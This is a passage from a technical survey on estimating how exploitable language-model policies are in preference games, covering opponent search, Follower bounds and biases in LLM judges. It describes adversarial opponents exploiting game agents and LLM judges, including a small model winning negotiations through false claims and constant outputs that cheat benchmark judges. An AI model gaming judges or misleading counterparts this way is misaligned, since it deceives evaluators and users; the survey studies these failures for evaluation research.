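Neither protocol gives an upper bound on exploitability. If the search finds no winning opponent, the model may be close to a von Neumann winner, or the searcher may be weak. Researchers on other games have dealt with this ambiguity for years, and in small games they can check a searcher against the exact exploitability.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) combined reinforcement learning with tree search to train opponents against frozen programs. They compared their method with local best response, which Lisý and Bowling developed for poker. It works out which cards the frozen program may hold, looks a short way ahead and values each position with a simple poker rule. Each gap in the table is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response, which corresponds to the duality gap. A2C is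 a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | Frozen policy | Exact gap | Share found by trained opponent | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | random | 1.56 | 94% | – |
| Liar's Dice | A2C agent | 1.58 | 97% | – |
| Leduc poker | random | 4.74 | 86% | – |
| Leduc poker | A2C agent | 4.78 | 93% | – |
| Texas Hold'em | always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
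| Texas Hold'em | always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99% |
| Texas Hold'em | random | 8.80 | 99% | 65% |

In the two small games, the trained opponents found most of the gap. A version that stored its values in a table instead of a network did better against the random policy, finding 97% of the gap in Liar's Dice and 99.6% in Leduc poker.

The Hold'em rows come from a two-player version with four betting options and about $4 \times 10^{13}$ situations a player can face. Each method missed about a third of the gap against one policy, where the other method found almost all of it. Timbers and colleagues can explain both failures. The poker rule in local best response assumes that the opponent always calls, so it perfectly fits the policy that does, and a short look ahead isn't enough to exploit random play. Someone evaluating language models has no such explanation in advance, which is a good reason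 to run several kinds of search and report the highest re-scored result.

Searching over more actions doesn't always produce a stronger opponent. Timbers and colleagues found that local best response did better when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the pot or go all in. Its rule for valuing positions was wrong often enough that the extra options made it do worse.

The same experiments show why an equilibrium strategy is poor at finding an opponent's weaknesses. CFR+, an algorithm that came extremely close to equilibrium at Leduc poker, beat the A2C agent but won only 30% of what a best response would have won. Equilibrium play limits how much a player can lose, but it isn't designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

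In larger games, Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against their own versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. In chess, the opponent learned to beat a version trained for 50,000 batches but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Those later versions were almost certainly beatable, because the chess agent could not beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program, without search, or levels above 5 with search. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent failed because it started from random weights and never won a game, so it had no wins to learn from.

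In Go, an AlphaZero agent won every game against two older programs, even without search. Those results didn't reveal a weakness that a trained opponent then found and exploited in a highly effective way. More search by the agent delayed the discovery but didn't prevent it. The opponent steered the game into positions where the agent predicted a win and passed, which ended the game. Human players would then have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win, but most computer versions of Go score the board as it stands. One can therefore blame the scoring for the loss instead of the agent, and a similar doubt arises in a preference game when an opponent wins by fooling the judge.

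In the best-known example, from 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Later defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents still beat the defended programs. Tests of a defence therefore need to include opponents trained after it was in place.

Each large run by Timbers and colleagues lasted one day and used 64 of Google's TPU chips to play games and 4 to learn. In a game as small as Leduc poker, their method takes 150 seconds and an exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, so training an opponent makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible.

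They also suggest reporting how hard the winning opponent was to find. A strong chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Similarly, in a preference game, a model that loses every comparison to a single strange text and a model that loses to almost any answer both have an exploitability of 0.5. The number of candidates or training steps that the search needed would distinguish the two models.

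Studies of the board game Diplomacy have tested opponents found by sampling and by training. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports lower bounds on exploitability from opponents that sample candidate moves and keep the best. When the opponents were all built the same way, two of the trained agents were less exploitable than an agent that had learned from human games. This difference was less clear when each agent faced the strongest opponent found for it. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), the best opponents came from training against the frozen agent, because training also taught them which moves were worth sampling. If the same holds for text, best-of-N results will tend to understate exploitability, and it will be risky to rank two models by them.

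### Language models

A brief literature search found no paper that freezes a trained policy in a language-model preference game, trains a best response to it and reports the resulting gap, though one may exist. The method is used elsewhere. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), for instance, trains small networks against frozen checkpoints of a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with a separate opponent for each seat.

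The closest language-model experiment is in Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Two models play a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, both players get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then proposes how to split the coins.

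Piche and colleagues froze OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning setting and trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to maximise its own payoff against it. After about 50 training steps the smaller model pulled ahead, and its lead kept growing. One of its tricks was to claim that it deserved more of the coins because scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore exploit one with 120 billion, at least when it can train against that specific model.

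Piche and colleagues then froze models they had trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that rewards cooperation but also retaliation. New opponents trained against these models couldn't exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. This result is an average over eight runs, but one winning opponent is enough to show that a model can be exploited. The strongest opponent, once re-scored, therefore matters more than the average for a lower bound on exploitability.

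In Trust-and-Split, unlike in a preference game, both players can gain at once, so a best response may also help the model it responds to. Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in such games. The procedure still applies to preference games, where it would be simpler to run because each side gives just one response.

### The adversarial search in ENPO

One recent training method does search for an adversary. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* introduces ENPO (Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization), which chooses an "explorer" policy in each round and collects comparisons on its responses. Let $\pi_t$ be the current policy, let $\pi$ be some alternative to it, and let $d(y) = \log(\pi_t(y)/\pi(y))$ be their disagreement about a response. ENPO picks the explorer $\tilde\pi$, together with the alternative $\pi$, to maximise

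$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{t-1}}[d(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde\pi}[d(y)]\big)^2}{\lambda + S(\pi)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant and $S(\pi)$ adds up the squared differences in $d$ between the paired responses collected so far, averaged within each round. The ratio is large when two policies disagree strongly on the explorer's responses but hardly at all on the existing data.

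This formula does not include a win rate. If thousands of comparisons already show that an answer beats the current policy 70% of the time, a best response would give that answer, but the formula gives the explorer little reward for it because the data already covers it. The explorer may also favour an answer that turns out to lose, since its purpose is to find where the game is still unknown. Its win rate would be a valid lower bound on exploitability, like any opponent's, but probably a weak one.

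In theory, ENPO can output the policy with the smallest duality gap among all its rounds, but this requires measuring the gap. DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the search with a surrogate that takes less compute. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DENPO's best setting had a win rate of 58.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o mini as the judge, compared with 53.7% for INPO, and 55.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.8%. These scores, too, are against fixed baselines, and the reported results don't include the duality gap.

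### An opponent that sees the answer

All the opponents so far respond to a policy. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* studies a more powerful one, which responds to the actual answer. A Leader answers the prompt, and a Follower reads that answer before giving its own. The optimal Follower wins with probability

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\max_{y'} P(y' \succ y \mid x)\right].$$

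An ordinary best response has to choose one $y'$ for each prompt and use it against everything the policy might say. The Follower can choose a different $y'$ for each answer, so it does at least as well:

$$\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) \;\le\; F(\pi), \qquad E(\pi) \;\le\; F(\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This is an upper bound, which no search can provide. It is exact for a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt, because seeing that answer reveals nothing new. It is also exact when a single score determines the preferences, since the highest-scoring answer is then the best reply to any answer.

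When preferences form a cycle, the bound can be very loose. In the cycle with 70% win rates, the Follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B, so it wins 70% of the time against every policy. The bound on the uniform mixture's exploitability is therefore 0.2, although its actual exploitability is 0. If every win in the cycle were certain, the bound would be 0.5, which is the highest exploitability any policy can have.

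It can even rank policies in the wrong order. In one example population, 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. The von Neumann winner gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%.

| Policy | Exploitability | Upper bound from the Follower |
|---|---|---|
| always A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| von Neumann winner | 0 | 0.16 |

A Leader that trains against an optimal Follower would choose "always A" here. This is reasonable if users ask for an improved version of each answer, but "always A" isn't the least exploitable policy in the preference game.

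For text, the bound is probably loose even without large cycles. An opponent that can read the model's answer can copy it and correct its one mistake, which may win most of the time against every answer the model gives, but an opponent that has to respond without seeing it can't do this.

The bound is also hard to use in practice, because it holds for the optimal Follower, which nobody can compute for text. A trained Follower may fall short of the optimum, so its win rate is not an upper bound on exploitability. It is not a lower bound either, because the Follower has seen the answer it competes with.

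The Follower's win rate can still give a valid lower bound if the evaluator shows the Follower one answer from the model and compares the Follower's improved version with a different answer from the same model. The Follower then has no unfair advantage, so it is an ordinary opponent.

One published result has this form. The experiments compared several trained versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, using a preference model. In the round-robin comparison, the Follower improved answers from its own Leader without access to its rivals' answers. The lower bounds below follow from the Follower's win rates.

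| Model under test | Leader's win rate | Follower's win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.4% | 80.0% | 0.300 |
| RLOO, a form of RLHF | 61.3% | 65.6% | 0.156 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 50.3% | 59.4% | 0.094 |

Nash-MD-PG looks almost unexploitable when the Leader is the only opponent, because the lower bound on its duality gap is less than 0.01. The Follower raises that bound to 0.19, even though it was trained to beat its own Leader rather than Nash-MD-PG. An opponent trained to beat Nash-MD-PG might raise the bound further.

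In a separate test, four models each revised answers from Nash-MD-PG to try to improve them. The revisions beat the originals 36.3% of the time for the starting model, 36.9% for RLOO, 49.3% for Nash-MD-PG itself and 60.0% for the trained Follower. Only the Follower won more than half the time. An evaluator who had tested just the other three would have found no weakness in Nash-MD-PG, even though those models also had the original answers to work from.

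## Errors in the preference model or judge

The trained Follower beats Nash-MD-PG according to one preference model. People reading the same pairs of answers might choose differently, and Nash-MD-PG's exploitability would then be different too, because a policy's exploitability depends on who or what judges the comparisons.

### Three games

Nash-style training involves up to three preference functions. The training preference model defines the game that the policy learns to play, and the evaluating judge defines the game used to measure the result. Users care about a third game, in which $P^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$.

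Zhou and colleagues used one classifier to define both the training game and the evaluation game. They called its output the "ground truth preference" and added that people or other models could replace it. The experiment is therefore a clean test of optimisation, but it can't show whether people like the results. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks how to design the escape in a game about robbing a convenience store. The EGPO model replied that designing such a game would be a crime and suggested a puzzle game instead, while the MPO model started designing the game. Zhou and colleagues point out that EGPO's responses explain the harm and offer a safe alternative. Many people would still prefer MPO's answer here, but a single example is weak evidence.

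Tiapkin and colleagues used separate judges for training and evaluation, and based the training judge on Gemma-2-2B. Nash Prox won 56% of comparisons against Online IPO under a judge it had not trained with, so the win is less likely to come only from quirks of the training judge.

### When a small gap carries over

Suppose the judge's preference function $J$ differs from $P^*$ by at most $\delta$ on every pair of responses to every prompt. Win rates are averages over such pairs, so they also differ by at most $\delta$. If $\pi'$ is a best response to $\pi$ in the people's game, then

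$$E_J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac12 \;\ge\; P^*(\pi' \succ \pi) - \delta - \tfrac12 \;=\; E_{P^*}(\pi) - \delta.$$

Exchanging $J$ and $P^*$ gives the other direction, so

$$\left|E_J(\pi) - E_{P^*}(\pi)\right| \le \delta,$$

and the duality gaps differ by at most $2\delta$. The same holds in the regularised game, because the KL penalties don't depend on the judge.

The difference can equal the bound. If people's preferences form the cycle with 70% win rates and the judge scores every pair as a tie, $\delta$ is 0.2. The exploitability of "Always A" is then 0 under the judge's preferences and 0.2 under people's preferences.

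The bound can be tightened, since only errors in win rates against $\pi$ matter:

$$\left|E_J(\pi) - E_{P^*}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_y \left|J(y \succ \pi \mid x) - P^*(y \succ \pi \mid x)\right|\right].$$

The judge's errors partly cancel if it overrates $y$ against some of the policy's responses and underrates it against others, which can't happen if the policy always gives the same response. In either version, the maximum is over every possible response, including those that neither model has written.

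### A best response looks for the errors

Developers normally measure a judge's average error on typical responses. That average gives no useful bound on $\delta$, as the two-world proof showed for preference models. Suppose one in 100,000 responses from the reference policy is of a type that the judge prefers 95% of the time and people prefer 5% of the time. These responses add less than 0.00002 to the average error, but an opponent that gives only responses of this type wins 95% of its comparisons according to the judge.

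Moderate errors are enough to mislead a search. Suppose people judge 64 candidate responses to be tied with the model, but the judge's win rate for each candidate has a fixed error, and these errors have a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest-scoring candidate then has a win rate of about 62% on average. Random noise of the same size would produce the same score at first, but comparing the candidate with new responses from the model would bring it back to about 50%. A fixed error remains in the new comparisons, so the score stays at about 62%.

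In the regularised game, the best response depends exponentially on each response's win rate. If the judge overestimates a response's win rate by 0.3, its odds under the best response rise by a factor of about 20 at $\beta = 0.1$ and $10^{13}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. A stronger penalty (larger $\beta$) therefore reduces the effect of such errors, but also hides real weaknesses.

Munos and colleagues argue that preference models depend less than reward models on which policy generated the training data. With unlimited data and a perfect model, the correct preference between two responses is the same wherever the responses came from. They add that with finite data, the accuracy for a pair depends on how much of the training data is similar to it. The preference model's verdicts therefore become less reliable as an opponent's responses become less like the training data.

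*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration on an identifiable group of comparisons, such as those involving answers from the judge's own model family. It adjusts the judge's probabilities to bound the bias of many groups at once. The adjusted judge is harder to exploit than one that is right only on average across all comparisons. But an opponent can still pick the most overrated response in a group, because the method bounds the group's average error, not its maximum error.

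### What a win rate of 80% can mean

An opponent's win rate according to the judge equals its win rate according to people plus the judge's average error on the pairs compared. If the judge reports an 80% win rate, people may prefer the opponent's answers 80% of the time, or they may prefer them 40% of the time and the judge overrates them by 40 points. More comparisons by the same judge can't distinguish these two cases.

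In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built models that gave the same irrelevant output to every prompt. These models achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. If the Arena-Hard score is treated as a plain win rate, the benchmark's baseline, GPT-4-0314, has an exploitability of at least 0.33 in the game scored by the judge. This is not evidence that GPT-4-0314 has a weakness in the game scored by people, where almost any real answer should beat such an output.

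Errors in the judge are still worth finding, because a policy trained with the same judge may learn to exploit them too.

### Order, length and style

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models as judges. Some tests used pairs of answers with the same content, where one answer was longer or used markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share against it. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of correct verdicts on LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive.

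| Judge | Bias towards length | Bias towards markdown | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 80.0% | 78.5% |

If ties count as half a win, a bias score of $b$ corresponds to a win rate of $(1+b)/2$ and an exploitability of $b/2$. When Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge, an opponent can beat a policy that writes plain prose 88% of the time on such prompts by reformatting the same content, so the policy's exploitability is about 0.38. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, which implies an exploitability of 0.07, though with so few pairs that preference could be due to chance. On the same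 pairs, every model judge except GPT-4o chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time.

Newer judges have different faults from older ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) counted how many verdicts changed after an irrelevant change to the prompt, beyond the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond this baseline for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two from 2024. All five newer judges also penalised padding in the better answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. An opponent that exploits an older judge by writing long answers could therefore lose under a newer one. However, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that some judges that compare images as well as text still strongly favour wordier answers.

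GPT-4o had almost no position bias when Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie. When Lukassen and colleagues showed different answers and required a choice, GPT-4o was one of the two older judges whose verdicts changed at least 21 times in 100. Both results can hold because a judge can have no general preference for the first position and still reverse its verdict on many close pairs.

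Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Most are fine-tuned language models, so they resemble the classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have changed their clarity as well as their tone. For four kinds of change, including order and tone, the typical model kept its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts but shifted its probability by more than 0.1. A win rate computed from probabilities includes these shifts, which a count of reversed verdicts would miss.

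A judge is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, but the better-calibrated models here were not less biased. A judge can also give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. Six of the eight models gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when a prompt from the preference datasets was repeated, and all six were biased.

### Agreement with people

How often judges agree with people depends on the task and on how a study treats ties. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges reached over 80% agreement on general chat tasks. Soumik tested five judges with several prompting methods, and they matched the human label on 58% to 71% of 400 pairs from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Soumik counted a "tie" verdict as wrong unless the human label was also a tie, which makes the test stricter.

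Neither number gives a value of $\delta$. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a judge that always chooses that answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, the highest rate possible for that pair. But the judge's preference is 1 where the true preference is 0.7, so its error is 0.3.

A judge can change the equilibrium even when it sides with the majority on every pair. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. The von Neumann winner then gives A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time. Under a judge that always sides with the majority, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, so the von Neumann winner gives each answer a third of the time. People prefer "always A" to that mixture (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 60% of the time. The mixture therefore has a gap of 0.2 in the people's game, although its gap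 in the judge's game is zero. To avoid this, a judge has to estimate what share of people prefer an answer, but a test against individual verdicts rewards it for picking the more popular one.

### Both orders

A preference game requires $J(y \succ y') + J(y' \succ y) = 1$. A judge with a position bias violates this. If the answer shown first gains ten percentage points and the evaluator always shows the opponent first, a copy of the model appears to beat the original 60% of the time. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders restores the equality. Zhou and colleagues don't mention swapping the order when they describe their evaluation, and an order effect of one point would be enough to reverse EGPO's narrowest win over MPO, which was 50.6%.

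Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders can still give the wrong result. If the judge reverses its verdict when the order changes, the average is a tie, even if one answer is clearly better. This is why the judges in the table had fewer correct verdicts on LLMBar after seeing both orders, with GPT-4o losing 11 points. These ties also pull win rates towards 50%, which understates real differences and can hide part of a model's exploitability. Asking in both orders also doesn't remove bias from length, formatting or tone, because those stay with the answer when it moves.

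### A second judge

If an opponent beats the model under the judge that guided the search but not under another judge, it may have exploited an error in the first judge. The search must not use the second judge to choose candidates or checkpoints, or it will also select for that judge's errors.

Agreement between the judges is convincing only if they have different faults. Suppose half of the strong opponents found by a search exploit a real weakness and half exploit a fault of the first judge, and the second judge confirms 90% of the real weaknesses. If the second judge shares 10% of the first judge's faults, the probability that a win confirmed by both is real is 90%. If it shares 80% of them, the probability is 53%, barely above the 50% before the check.

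The evidence suggests that judges often make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how strongly each prompt tended to make judges change their verdicts, and the estimates for typed decision models and 2026 language models had a correlation of 0.95. Some of the changed answers may really have been worse, which only human judgements could show. Lukassen and colleagues also cite a study of rubric grading in which language models repeated about 96% of one typed decision model's most confident wrong answers.

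Tiapkin and colleagues' second judge is larger than the first, but both judges and the policy come from Google's Gemma family. Judges can favour text from their own family, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that this bias is hard to distinguish from a real difference in quality. Every trained model started from the same Gemma checkpoint, so a general bias towards Gemma text would not favour one method over another, but a bias towards a particular style, shared by both judges, still could. A judge from another family would make the check stronger.

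### Asking people about the winning opponent

People can't make the hundreds of thousands of comparisons that a search may need, but they can check the opponent it finds. That opponent's win rate under human judgments, minus one half, is a lower bound on exploitability in the game defined by human preferences. Because the judge is used only to find the opponent, its errors can make the search less effective but can't invalidate the bound. The estimate of the bound still has the usual sampling error.

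People have to compare new responses from both models on all the test prompts. Showing them only the pairs where the judge preferred the opponent biases the result. Suppose the opponent is a copy of the model, and the judge agrees with people 70% of the time. People will then prefer the copy in 70% of the pairs where the judge preferred it, which looks like an exploitability of 0.2 even though the copy's true win rate is 50%.

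This check can expose false alarms, but not weaknesses that the judge missed. The typed decision models tested by Lukassen and colleagues penalised answers with citations, but those citations were invented, so the penalty may have been sensible. If a judge also penalised genuine citations, a search that relied on it would miss an opponent that people prefer because it cites its sources. To find such cases, people need to compare some responses that the judge rejected.

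Lukassen and colleagues cite a study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people too. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that agreement between judges and people varies with the raters' expertise. A human check therefore measures exploitability for the people who took part, which may differ from exploitability for experts or for the model's users.

### Pooling raters and prompts

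The people's game is itself an average over different people. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the raters, the pooled exploitability satisfies

$$E_{\text{pooled}}(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_g s_g\, E_g(\pi),$$

because one opponent has to face all the groups on the left, while each group can have its own best response on the right.

Pooling data from different raters can hide cycles completely. Suppose half the raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the other half have the reverse preferences. In the pooled data, every pair is a tie and every policy has an exploitability of zero. Within either group, "always A" has an exploitability of 0.2.

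Pooling can also create a cycle even when each person has a consistent ranking, as it did with the three people in the first section. The table shows exploitability in each person's own game and in the pooled game.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average of the three | Pooled game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| one third each | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

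The uniform mixture is unbeatable in the pooled game, but for each person, an opponent that always gives that person's favourite beats it 83% of the time. Averaged over the three separate games, the mixture is no less exploitable than "always A", although its exploitability is spread evenly across them.

The same numbers apply if the three people are three prompts and A, B and C are models whose answers have those rankings. The pooled game is the right one for people, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer and so can't adapt to each person. But a model does receive the prompt, so an opponent can give the best answer to each of the three prompts and beat each model 83% of the time. An opponent can also adapt to whatever the prompt reveals about the person, such as their language.

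Evaluators can also pool judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge. Averaging reduces the effect of a fault that only one judge has. If an opponent wins every comparison under one of five judges and ties under the other four, its pooled win rate is 60%, and the apparent exploitability falls from 0.5 under that judge alone to 0.1. Averaging reduces the measured exploitability by the same amount when the weakness is real but only one of the five judges can detect it.
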